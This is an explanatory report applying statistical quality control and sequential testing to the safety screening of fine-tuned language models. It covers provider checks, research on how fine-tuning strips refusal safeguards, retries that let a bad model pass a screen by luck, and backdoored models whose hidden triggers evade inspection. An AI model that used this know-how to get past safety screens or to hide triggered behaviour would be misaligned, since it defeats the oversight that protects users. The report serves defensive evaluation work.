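# Statistical quality control for large fleets of customized AI models

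## Customized models and how providers check them today

Several technology companies let customers adapt a large language model, an AI system that answers questions and writes text or code, to a specific job. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the company trains the model further on them to produce a new model for that customer. A company that runs such a service, the provider, can end up hosting thousands of these customized models. All of them descend from a few models that their developers trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some will have lost part of that training, either because a customer wanted to remove it or by accident, since even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards.

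Studying every customized model closely would be slow and expensive. Manufacturers of telephone parts faced a similar problem a century ago, and their engineers responded with statistical quality control. They inspected a sample of parts, calculated how often a sample would lead them to the wrong conclusion, and plotted the results over time to catch changes in production early. No provider appears to have published a similar scheme for customized models, but the mathematics has existed for decades, and researchers have begun to measure the error rates it requires.

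### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The provider starts with a base model. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, shifting the weights until the answers come closer to those examples. The result is called a derived model. Fine-tuning takes very little data. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones in its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Google suggests 100 to 500 in its Google Cloud guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

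Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each derived model is as large as its base model and needs its own place in memory. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Take one of the model's tables of weights, a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the model computes with

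W′ = W + (α/r) · B A

The rank r is a small number and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. For this one matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts d × k numbers, while LoRA adjusts r × (d + k). If the matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 32, LoRA adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 1.6% as many.

Rank 32 is the default on Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the San Francisco company Thinking Machines Lab, according to University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. The adapter is a file of tens of megabytes, and a server can swap one for another without reloading the base model. LoRA also makes training cheaper because many customers' training runs can share one pool of computers, which is why Thinking Machines Lab chose it for Tinker. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*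 (2025) notes that LoRA models often give poorer output than fully fine-tuned ones, though Thinking Machines Lab has described a version that it says closes the gap.

An adapter takes little compute to make and little storage to keep, but a safety test has to run the whole model, including the base weights. LoRA has therefore reduced the compute needed to produce a derived model far more than the compute needed to test one. A single customer can also produce several models. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each full pass through the training data and keeps the last three. It also lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. On Tinker, customers can save a checkpoint at any point in training and publish it for others to load, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*. A provider that wants to inspect "each model" must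 first decide which of these copies count.

The best public figure for the number of customized models is old, dating from 4 April 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 opened in August 2023. Even 200,000 models, the lowest reading of that phrase, would average about 800 new models a day over those eight months or so. Many were probably trials that nobody used for long, so the figure is a better guide to how quickly customers create models than to how many are in use at any one time.

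### The checks that providers describe

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest account of the sequence, covering OpenAI models that customers fine-tune on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before training, an automatic filter scans the uploaded examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Otherwise, training goes ahead. Before the customer can deploy the model, a second automatic check runs simulated conversations with it and looks for harmful responses in the same categories. Microsoft blocks the model if it produces them at above "an acceptable rate".

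OpenAI's own guide describes only a test of the finished model, but that test is broader. It covers 13 categories, including harassment, advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any one category fail. The customer can see which categories failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

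In the language of quality control, OpenAI and Microsoft both carry out 100% inspection with a screen, a cheap automatic check that can run on every item. This is a good starting point, and more than many factories do. But neither company's documents give the threshold, the number of test prompts, or how often the test blocks a sound model or passes a bad one, so readers can't judge how well the screen works. The number of prompts matters as much as the threshold. Two harmful answers out of 20 and 100 out of 1,000 are both a rate of 10%, but the first is much weaker evidence about the model. The companies have a reason to keep thresholds private, since a customer who knows the pass mark can train up to it, but they have less reason to withhold error rates.

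Microsoft logs only whether each model is deployable, which limits any statistical scheme built on its procedure. A provider can use these verdicts to track the share of models it blocks each week. To see whether the models that pass are drifting towards the limit, it would also need each model's harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer.

When a model fails, Microsoft invites the customer to review the data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for the blocked run. OpenAI suggests that customers use the list of failed categories to guide retraining. This feedback is useful to an honest customer, but repeated attempts also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a customer's data reliably produces a model that should fail, and each version has a 10% chance of passing. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass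 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Neither company mentions a limit on attempts in these documents.

A provider can also monitor how customers use the models it hosts. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns an organization whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and can cut off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. But OpenAI describes this system for GPT-5 and later models, while the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family.

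### Who offers fine-tuning, and who ends up with the weights

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start new jobs, so OpenAI's self-serve fleet (all the derived models it hosts for these customers) can only shrink. Existing models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which can remove a whole family at once. OpenAI has set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. A sampling plan would still make sense for the remaining models, but a chart of newly made models would get no new data.

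Other companies still offer customization. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, and expected to be the only provider still offering it from April 2026. It has also added open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, such as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In April 2026 it made reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers, available for o4-mini from more data-center regions (Microsoft, 2026). Its safety page names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear how far the same test covers the other models.

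Google trains adapters for its Gemini models. Google Cloud customers can add an automatic evaluation after tuning and choose what it measures. Google's own sample code measures fluency, which cannot replace a safety test. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning and lets customers write their own training loop.

Tinker gives customers the most control of the services here. It opened in October 2025 with 14 base models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The customer's code determines what the model trains on next and how it is rewarded. The sequence on Azure is therefore hard to copy, because there may be no complete data file to filter before training and no single moment at which the model is finished. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines Lab reserves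 the "right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do, which is a looser commitment than testing every model.

Tinker customers can also download their trained weights with an export command from Thinking Machines Lab, and can merge the adapter into the base weights to get an ordinary standalone model. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* likewise advertises open models that customers turn into "custom models you own". Customers of closed services usually access their models through the provider. OpenAI's customers call their model by its ID through OpenAI's interface, and Google's tuning job ends with an endpoint, an address for calling the model on Google's cloud. Microsoft lets a customer copy a fine-tuned model between regions and subscriptions, but only within the same organization's account.

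Inspection loses most of its value once a customer downloads a model, because the provider no longer controls it. Thinking Machines Lab argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning is less risky than releasing weights because the provider can monitor use, keep guardrails in place and withdraw access, while a release is irreversible. The same reasoning applies when a single customer exports a model. If a later audit finds a fault, the provider can switch off a hosted model, but if the model has been downloaded it can at most close the customer's account. A provider that allows downloads therefore needs to inspect models before export. Even this has limited effect when the base model is public, because a customer the provider turns away can fine-tune the same model on rented machines.

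### Quality control, from telephone parts to models

Statistical quality control developed in the Bell telephone system, where Walter Shewhart, a physicist at its manufacturing company, Western Electric, sketched the first control chart in May 1924. The chart plots a measure of quality, such as the share of faulty parts in each day's output, with limits on either side of the usual level, by convention three standard deviations away. Some variation is always present, and Shewhart attributed it to chance causes that are not worth investigating individually. A point outside the limits suggests an assignable cause that engineers should look for, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. For a fine-tuning service, the assignable cause might be a new base model, or a popular data set that weakens safeguards.

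Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on a different problem, how to decide whether to accept a batch of finished goods, called a lot, without examining every item. They published their method in 1929 and extensive tables for it in the 1940s. The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. In the Dodge–Romig scheme, inspectors then examine every item in a rejected lot, which limits expensive full inspection to the lots that fail sampling.

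Any test based on a sample can be wrong in two ways. It can reject something good, which is called the producer's risk because the maker bears the loss, or accept something bad, which is called the consumer's risk. On a fine-tuning service, the producer is the customer, who supplied the training data, and the consumers are the people who use the derived model or are harmed by its misuse.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between passing defective models and blocking sound ones. Suppose a provider wants no model with a harmful-response rate above 1%, so it tests each model on 50 random prompts and blocks any that gives even one harmful answer. A model with a true rate of 4% is defective, but its chance of passing is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. The test also blocks a model with a true rate of 0.5% 22% of the time, even though that model meets the requirement. If the provider allows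 one harmful answer with the same number of prompts, it blocks fewer sound models but passes more defective ones. Reducing both errors takes more prompts or a better test.

### Two samples, two questions

That example used a sample of prompts to learn how a single model behaves. A provider with a large fleet may also sample models from the fleet to estimate what share are defective and to check for problems it has not yet noticed. Because prompts and models are drawn from different populations, a large sample of one does not make up for a small sample of the other.

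Suppose 100 models in a fleet of 10,000 are defective, each with the same 4% harmful-response rate as before, and the provider draws 200 models at random. The chance that the draw contains no defective models is about 13%, so even a perfect test would find none that often. The 50-prompt test misses 13% of the defective models it is given, which raises the chance of catching none to about 17%. Testing each of the 200 models with 5,000 prompts would bring that chance back down to about 13% but no lower, because the other 9,800 models would still be untested. To reduce it further, the provider has to draw more models or choose them by some sign of risk instead of at random.

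OpenAI and Microsoft both describe screening every finished model, so they currently sample prompts rather than models. Sampling models becomes useful for checks that are too expensive to run on every one, especially deep audits. AI agents can now carry out these audits, which are longer investigations of a single model and its training data.

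## What counts as a defective model, and how well tests measure it

A provider has to define a defect in writing before it can count defective models. A factory does this with a drawing that specifies tolerances. For a derived model, the requirement has to state which responses count as harmful, on which prompts, and how often the provider will tolerate them.

### Three ways to define a defect

Let p be the derived model's harmful-response rate on a stated set of prompts, and p₀ the base model's rate on the same set. Under an absolute limit, the derived model is defective if p is above a fixed number L, such as 5%. Under a relative limit, the model is defective if p − p₀ is above a fixed number D. Under a critical-response rule, the model is defective if it gives even one response of a kind the provider never accepts, such as sexual content involving a child.

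OpenAI and Microsoft both set an absolute limit for each category, and Microsoft does not let customers change its limits. An absolute limit gives the public the same protection whatever the base model, but it can hold a customer responsible for faults the base model already had. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) put 1,840 harmful prompts to Qwen-3-4B, a small open model. An automated judge flagged 27.0% of its answers before any fine-tuning, so under a 10% limit the model would fail even if a customer's training changed nothing.

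A relative limit isolates the effect of fine-tuning, but a model at 26% would pass if its base model was at 27%. The comparison also has to be with the original base model. Customers can fine-tune a model more than once, so a provider that compared each version with its immediate parent could pass five consecutive 2-point rises.

The strictness of the critical-response rule depends on how many prompts the inspector tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so few responses are strictly impossible. If one prompt in 10,000 draws a critical response, a test of 440 prompts has a 4% chance of seeing one, and a test of 50,000 has a chance above 99%. The rule therefore needs to specify the amount of testing. It also needs to have someone confirm each flagged response. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model has a 99% chance of at least one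 flag in 440 prompts.

Factory inspectors commonly grade defects as critical, major or minor and allow a different number of each. Microsoft's general-purpose safety evaluators, which customers can run on their own systems, grade single responses in a similar way. They score hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content from 0 to 7 and by default pass scores up to 3. For some other risks, such as insecure code, one detected instance fails the response. Microsoft calls the share of undesired responses the "defect rate". This report calls it the harmful-response rate, which describes a single model, to distinguish it from the share of models that are defective.

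A yes-or-no label hides large differences in severity. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the other with a stream of abuse. A toxicity classifier scored the replies 0.04 and 0.90 out of 1, but the benchmark's judge counted each as one harmful response.

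The three definitions work best together. A provider could apply the critical-response rule to the few worst kinds of content and an absolute limit to each remaining category. It could also look more closely at any model that shows a large rise over the base model, without blocking the model for that alone.

### Hard cases

A hospital pharmacist may need a model that discusses lethal doses, and a security tester may need one that writes attack code. If the base model refuses such requests and the test counts every answer as harmful, both numerical limits will classify a useful model as defective. SORRY-Bench, the set of 440 unsafe requests that Fraser and colleagues used, devotes one of its four domains to potentially unqualified advice, including medical advice. The sensible remedy is to set a different requirement for approved customers. OpenAI already has a special access program for life-science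 work that needs less restricted versions of its services. Such an exemption should cover only named categories, because a medical purpose does not make a model safe in other respects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the models they came from and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

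Specialized models also need specialized test prompts. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The paper calls this a collapse, but every fair-lending percentage it reports is a multiple of 1/24, so the test probably had 24 prompts and refusals fell from two to none. The rise in answers citing protected attributes is more informative. An absolute limit would have failed the model both before and after fine-tuning.

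A model can also fail a safety test by giving answers too incoherent to do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The model learned to answer with a single letter, and often did so when a prompt asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, marked many of these letters as unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The letter "C" alone is not a harmful response, but the model was incoherent only on the safety prompts. It still answered 87% of the science questions correctly, and it might do harm if someone put a dangerous request in multiple-choice form. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts to match the fine-tuning task, and measuring how incoherent the answers are as well as how harmful they look.

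The hardest case is a model that behaves safely until a prompt contains a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase known only to the customer. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that such a model, and even its training data, may look harmless to an inspector. The model meets both numerical limits on ordinary prompts, but it is still defective if the requirement covers every input a user could send. The requirement should cover every input, because the person who planted the trigger will use it. Under that requirement, passing a test is evidence that the model complies, but not proof, and the search for triggers should be part of deep audits.

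### How far ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Early experiments showed that the damage can be cheap to cause and can happen by accident. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarizes work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, made it answer a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless data sets also weakened both models' safeguards, though by less.

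*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, gave harmful answers before and after LoRA fine-tuning on 12 ordinary data sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, common sense and news. Each model answered harmful prompts from three benchmarks, BeaverTails (700 prompts), AdvBench (520) and HEx-PHI (330). Depending on the benchmark, the base models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 4.7% of prompts, and the fine-tuned models to between 18.6% and 30.8% on average.

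The rates behind these averages vary widely. Llama's rate on AdvBench was 0.8% after fine-tuning on a set of news articles and 85.6% after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, a general set of instructions and answers. Some of the figures are also uncertain. The Llama model trained on ARC scores 41.7%, 33.8% and 20.0% on the three benchmarks in the main results, but 8.6% in a later comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Several of the 12 data sets are multiple-choice, so judges may have misread some short answers as harmful, as Llama Guard did with the single-letter answers. Such errors can't explain the whole rise, because OpenHermes and other sets with free-form answers produced some of the highest rates.

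*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tests whether models lose their safeguards or just their competence. After harmless fine-tuning, the speech model Kimi-Audio complied with harmful AdvBench requests 53 percentage points more often. Its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points, and it could still follow instructions, so the increase seems to reflect weaker safeguards more than lost competence.

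Seth and colleagues measured refusals instead of harmful answers. They fine-tuned four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on up to five subjects each, and averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than before. Training on mathematics lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one Qwen model and by 64.5 points in one Llama model. Each result comes from a single training run.

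In other experiments, fine-tuning made some models safer. Qwen-3-4B fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on school mathematics problems. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared fine-tuned public models from the sharing site Hugging Face with the models they were built from. The fine-tuned models ranged from 14 points worse to 18 points better on a 100-point safety scale. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on two data sets that had made open models more harmful, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. If so, results from open models may overstate the damage on a commercial service.

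None of these studies gives the defective fraction of a real fleet. Researchers choose data sets because they are public and well known, and give each one equal weight, whereas a provider's customers may mostly train on support tickets or product descriptions. Han and Takahashi filtered public models by the quality of their documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had removed refusals. They say that their averages are not a population rate. Providers also screen the models they host, which removes some of the worst ones.

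Even for a known set of models, the defective fraction depends on the limit and the benchmark. The table applies three absolute limits to the published rates for the 24 models in *HyperSafe*.

| Limit on harmful-response rate | Defective on BeaverTails | Defective on AdvBench | Defective on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| 10% | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
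| 20% | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The same models could all be counted as defective, or only a third of them, depending on the limit and the test. A provider that publishes a defective fraction has to publish the limit and the test with it.

### The test as a measuring instrument

Before trusting a new gauge, engineers measure the same part several times and look at the scatter. A safety test for a language model needs the same check, and Fraser and colleagues have carried out one of the few direct studies. They use "repeatability" to mean how closely the results agree when someone runs the same test on the same model again. "Reproducibility" is how closely the results agree when someone repeats the fine-tuning with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

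They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two public sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Further runs trained Llama on answers it had written itself, bringing the total to 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the new content rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

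Repeated tests of one model gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Changing the training seed could make a larger difference than retesting. For example, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. With 440 prompts, chance differences in the answers would give scores near that level a standard deviation of about 0.02, and five results would typically span less than 0.05. The gap of 0.09 suggests that the seeds produced models that really differed, although it is the widest gap the researchers found.

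Test results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so a repeated test gives much the same answers. Most people use higher settings. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. At 0.7, one Llama model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and wrote the racist text in another. A provider that tests only at zero gets more consistent results, but they may misstate how harmful the model is at the settings customers use. It should test at settings its customers can choose, including extreme ones.

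### Errors from automated judges

Nobody can read every answer from thousands of models, so a second model usually decides which ones are harmful. Suppose this judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. A model with a true harmful-response rate p will then have a measured rate q, where

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

With invented values of s = 90%, f = 3% and p = 2%, the expected measured rate q is 4.7%. The provider would probably block this model under a 4% limit, even though its true rate is 2%. Testing more prompts won't help, because it only brings the measured rate closer to 4.7%. If the provider knows s and f from answers checked by hand, it can calculate the true rate as p = (q − f)/(s − f).

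The correction works only if s and f stay the same from one model to the next, and fine-tuning can change them, as with Llama Guard's false alarms on single-letter answers. The provider therefore needs hand-checked answers from a range of derived models, especially ones with unusual output formats.

Judges also disagree about ordinary answers. Han and Takahashi had three language models label 275,966 items, and all three agreed on 22.4% of them. Pairs of judges agreed between 36% and 54% of the time. Scoring the same answers with one judge at a time, instead of by majority vote, could make a safety patch that had appeared to help appear harmful.

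Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. SORRY-Bench's judge scores whether the model complied with the request, while Llama Guard classifies whether the answer is unsafe. An answer that explains why a plan is dangerous without helping to carry it out may count as both compliant and safe. For the small Llama-3.2-1B model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues often saw compliance rise during training while harmfulness fell. The choice of prompts can also reverse a verdict. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmful-response rate than its base model on SORRY-Bench prompts, but a higher one on prompts from another benchmark. A limit set relative to the base model's rate would have passed it on the SORRY-Bench prompts and might have failed it on the others.

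Commercial tests have the same weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note*, one GPT-4o model generates the adversarial test conversations and another labels the answers. Two models from one family may have the same blind spots, so the prompts and the labels could both miss some harmful behavior. Updating either model also changes the test.

### Splitting the variation in scores

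A provider can find out how much of the variation in its scores comes from real differences between models. It picks a range of customer data sets, trains five models on each with different seeds, and tests every model five times with 400 fresh prompts. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + effect of the data set + effect of the seed + test error

If the effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. The figures below are invented, and scores are in percentage points.

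Suppose the variance among a single model's five scores averages 2.25 across models. This is the test error variance, and it gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what 400 random prompts give when the true rate is near 10%. The provider then averages each model's five scores and finds that these averages have a variance of 4.45 among models trained on the same data. Test error accounts for 2.25/5 = 0.45 of that, which leaves 4.00 for the seeds. Finally, the provider finds a variance of 16.89 among the averages for whole data sets. Seeds and test error account for 4.45/5 = 0.89 of that, which leaves 16.00 for the data sets. The standard deviations are therefore 4 points for data sets, 2 for seeds and 1.5 for test error.

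Test error makes up only about 10% of the total variance here, so the test ranks models fairly well. It is much less reliable for deciding whether a model near the limit passes. Suppose the limit is 10% and test errors follow a normal distribution. A single test misclassifies a model 25% of the time if its true rate is 9% or 11%, but only about 2% of the time if its true rate is 7% or 13%. The number of misclassified models therefore depends mostly on how many lie near the limit. Averaging four tests would cut the 25% to 9%.

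Whether the seed counts as error depends on what the provider is judging. A finished model has one seed, and the seed's effect is a real property of that model. But if the provider wants to approve a data set so that the customer can retrain on it without another inspection, the seed adds uncertainty. The combined standard deviation from seeds and test error is √(4.00 + 2.25) = 2.5 points. A data set whose models average 12% would produce a passing score on 21% of attempts. In slightly more than half of those passes, the seed has produced a model that is truly under the limit, and the rest are test errors. The next model from the same data could easily be worse, so the provider should test each retrained model.

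A provider can also set the pass mark below the limit. With a mark of 7.5%, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% passes only about 5% of the time, but a sound model at 8% fails 63% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to give models that score between 7.5% and 10% a second, larger test than to block them.

These calculations assume that the test stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini describes retraining on an old data set with the same seed and settings. The new model failed OpenAI's safety tests, which the earlier one had passed. The data paired questions about data analysis with step-by-step plans, so it was not an obvious source of harm. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. This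 suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, which the reply doesn't identify, rather than a model close to the limit failing by chance.

A provider can tell an unlucky result from a changed test by keeping a few models with well-measured rates and retesting them at regular intervals and after every update. A control chart of their scores would show drift in the test that a log of verdicts alone might not reveal.

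## How many test prompts one model needs

The number of prompts needed to test each model depends mainly on how low the provider sets the limit on the harmful-response rate, and on whether the provider can stop testing early once the result is clear. The calculations below assume that the judge labels every answer correctly.

### What a clean test shows

If a model's harmful-response rate is p and the provider draws n prompts independently and at random, the chance that every answer is harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider wants a model at the limit to get through by luck no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

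n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A limit of 1% therefore takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The number is close to 3/p, so the formula is commonly called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how doctors use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a complication that no patient has had yet.

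The 95% confidence describes the procedure, under which a model with a rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The share of passing models that are sound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many defective models the provider tests.

HEx-PHI has 330 prompts. If these were random draws, a run with no harmful answers would show with 95% confidence that the model's rate of harmful answers is below 0.9%. One harmful answer would raise this bound to 1.4%, and ten would raise it to about 5%. A model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 would still have a run with none 72% of the time. The bound for any single kind of harm is much weaker. With 30 prompts in each of 11 categories, a run with no harmful answers would only show that each category's rate is below 9.5%. To show a rate below 1% in each of OpenAI's 13 categories, a provider would need 299 prompts per category,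 or 3,887 per model.

The rule also fails many sound models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a 22% chance that an event with a true rate of 0.5% never occurs in such a test, so a model at half the permitted rate would fail about four times out of five. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a rate of about one in 5,800. The zero-failure rule therefore suits the few critical responses that a sound model should almost never give. For ordinary categories, the provider needs a test that tolerates an occasional harmful answer.

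Even a clean run provides little evidence about the rate of a very rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean run should shift the odds between one harm rate and another half as large. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, it shifts the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but between 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the zero-failure rule would require almost 300,000 prompts.

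### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a quality-control test that stops as soon as there is enough evidence to pass or block. The provider first chooses two failure rates, one at which a model should pass and one at which it should be blocked. Suppose it chooses 2% and 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of blocking a model that fails 2% of the time and a 5% chance of passing one that fails 10% of the time.

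After each answer, the provider updates a likelihood ratio R, which is the probability of the answers so far if the rate is 10%, divided by their probability if the rate is 2%. R starts at 1. A harmless answer multiplies R by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918, and a harmful answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. The provider blocks the model if R is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, passes it if R is at most 1/19, and otherwise sends another prompt.

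A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 35 prompts, because 0.918 raised to the 35th power is just under 1/19. Each harmful answer delays a pass by about 20 prompts.

| Harmful answers so far | Prompt at which the model passes | Latest prompt at which this many leads to a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 55 | none |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

The smallest fixed-size plan with the same error limits uses 89 prompts and allows four harmful answers. Wald's approximate formula for the average length of his test gives 52 prompts for a 2% model and 31 for a 10% model. These figures are too low because R usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. An exact calculation gives about 55 and 38, which is 38% and 57% fewer than the fixed plan. No other test with the same error rates has a lower average for either model. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies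 Wald's method to AI agents whose success rate may have slipped from 90% to 80%. It gives an expected 52 trials for an agent that is still at 90%, compared with 109 in a fixed plan.

Some tests run much longer than average. About one in eight tests of a 2% model is still undecided after 89 prompts, so the provider needs a maximum number of prompts per test and a rule for tests that reach it still undecided.

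A pass after 35 prompts is also limited evidence, because a run of 35 harmless answers is, on its own, compatible with any rate of harmful answers up to about 8%. A model with a true rate of 5% passes roughly half the time, because the provider never specified whether such a model should pass or fail. Choosing stricter rates removes most of the saving in prompts for clean models. To separate 0.1% from 1% with the same error limits, Wald's test needs 326 harmless answers in a row, slightly more than the zero-failure rule requires. Its advantage is that one harmful answer adds about 250 prompts instead of failing the model outright.

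### Tests that can stop at any time

Wald's error rates assume that the provider follows the plan until R reaches a boundary. But the provider may run out of time, or want another 200 prompts after a borderline result. Checking results repeatedly in this way causes many false alarms with ordinary statistical tests. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies, checking the data up to 100 times in each and stopping at the first result past the usual 5% threshold. This gave false positives in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a method built for repeated checking.

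That method belongs to a family based on e-processes, which are easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose the provider wants to show that a model's rate is below a limit L. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the rate is L or higher. Before each answer it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − L). The answer then multiplies its money by

1 + λL if harmless, or 1 − λ(1 − L) if harmful

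If the true rate is exactly L, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the provider loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one unit, makes only fair or unfavorable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The provider can therefore pass a model when the running total of money, called the e-process, reaches 20 units. A model whose true rate is at or above L will then pass at most 5% of the time, however often the provider checks and whenever it stops. Statisticians call this guarantee "anytime-valid".

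The zero-failure rule amounts to betting the largest stake, so one harmful answer loses all the money. When L is 1%, it takes 299 harmless answers for the money to reach 20. With half that stake, it takes 595, but a harmful answer only halves the money, and it takes another 138 harmless answers to recover the loss. The provider can change the stake as it learns about the model, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the answer.

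Wald's likelihood ratio is the simplest e-process, and in the example above the two methods are almost the same. If the ratio is inverted so that harmless answers raise it, it reaches 20 after 36 harmless answers instead of 35. With only one more prompt, the provider can stop or continue testing at will. To block bad models with the same kind of guarantee, the provider runs a second e-process against the claim that the rate is 2% or lower.

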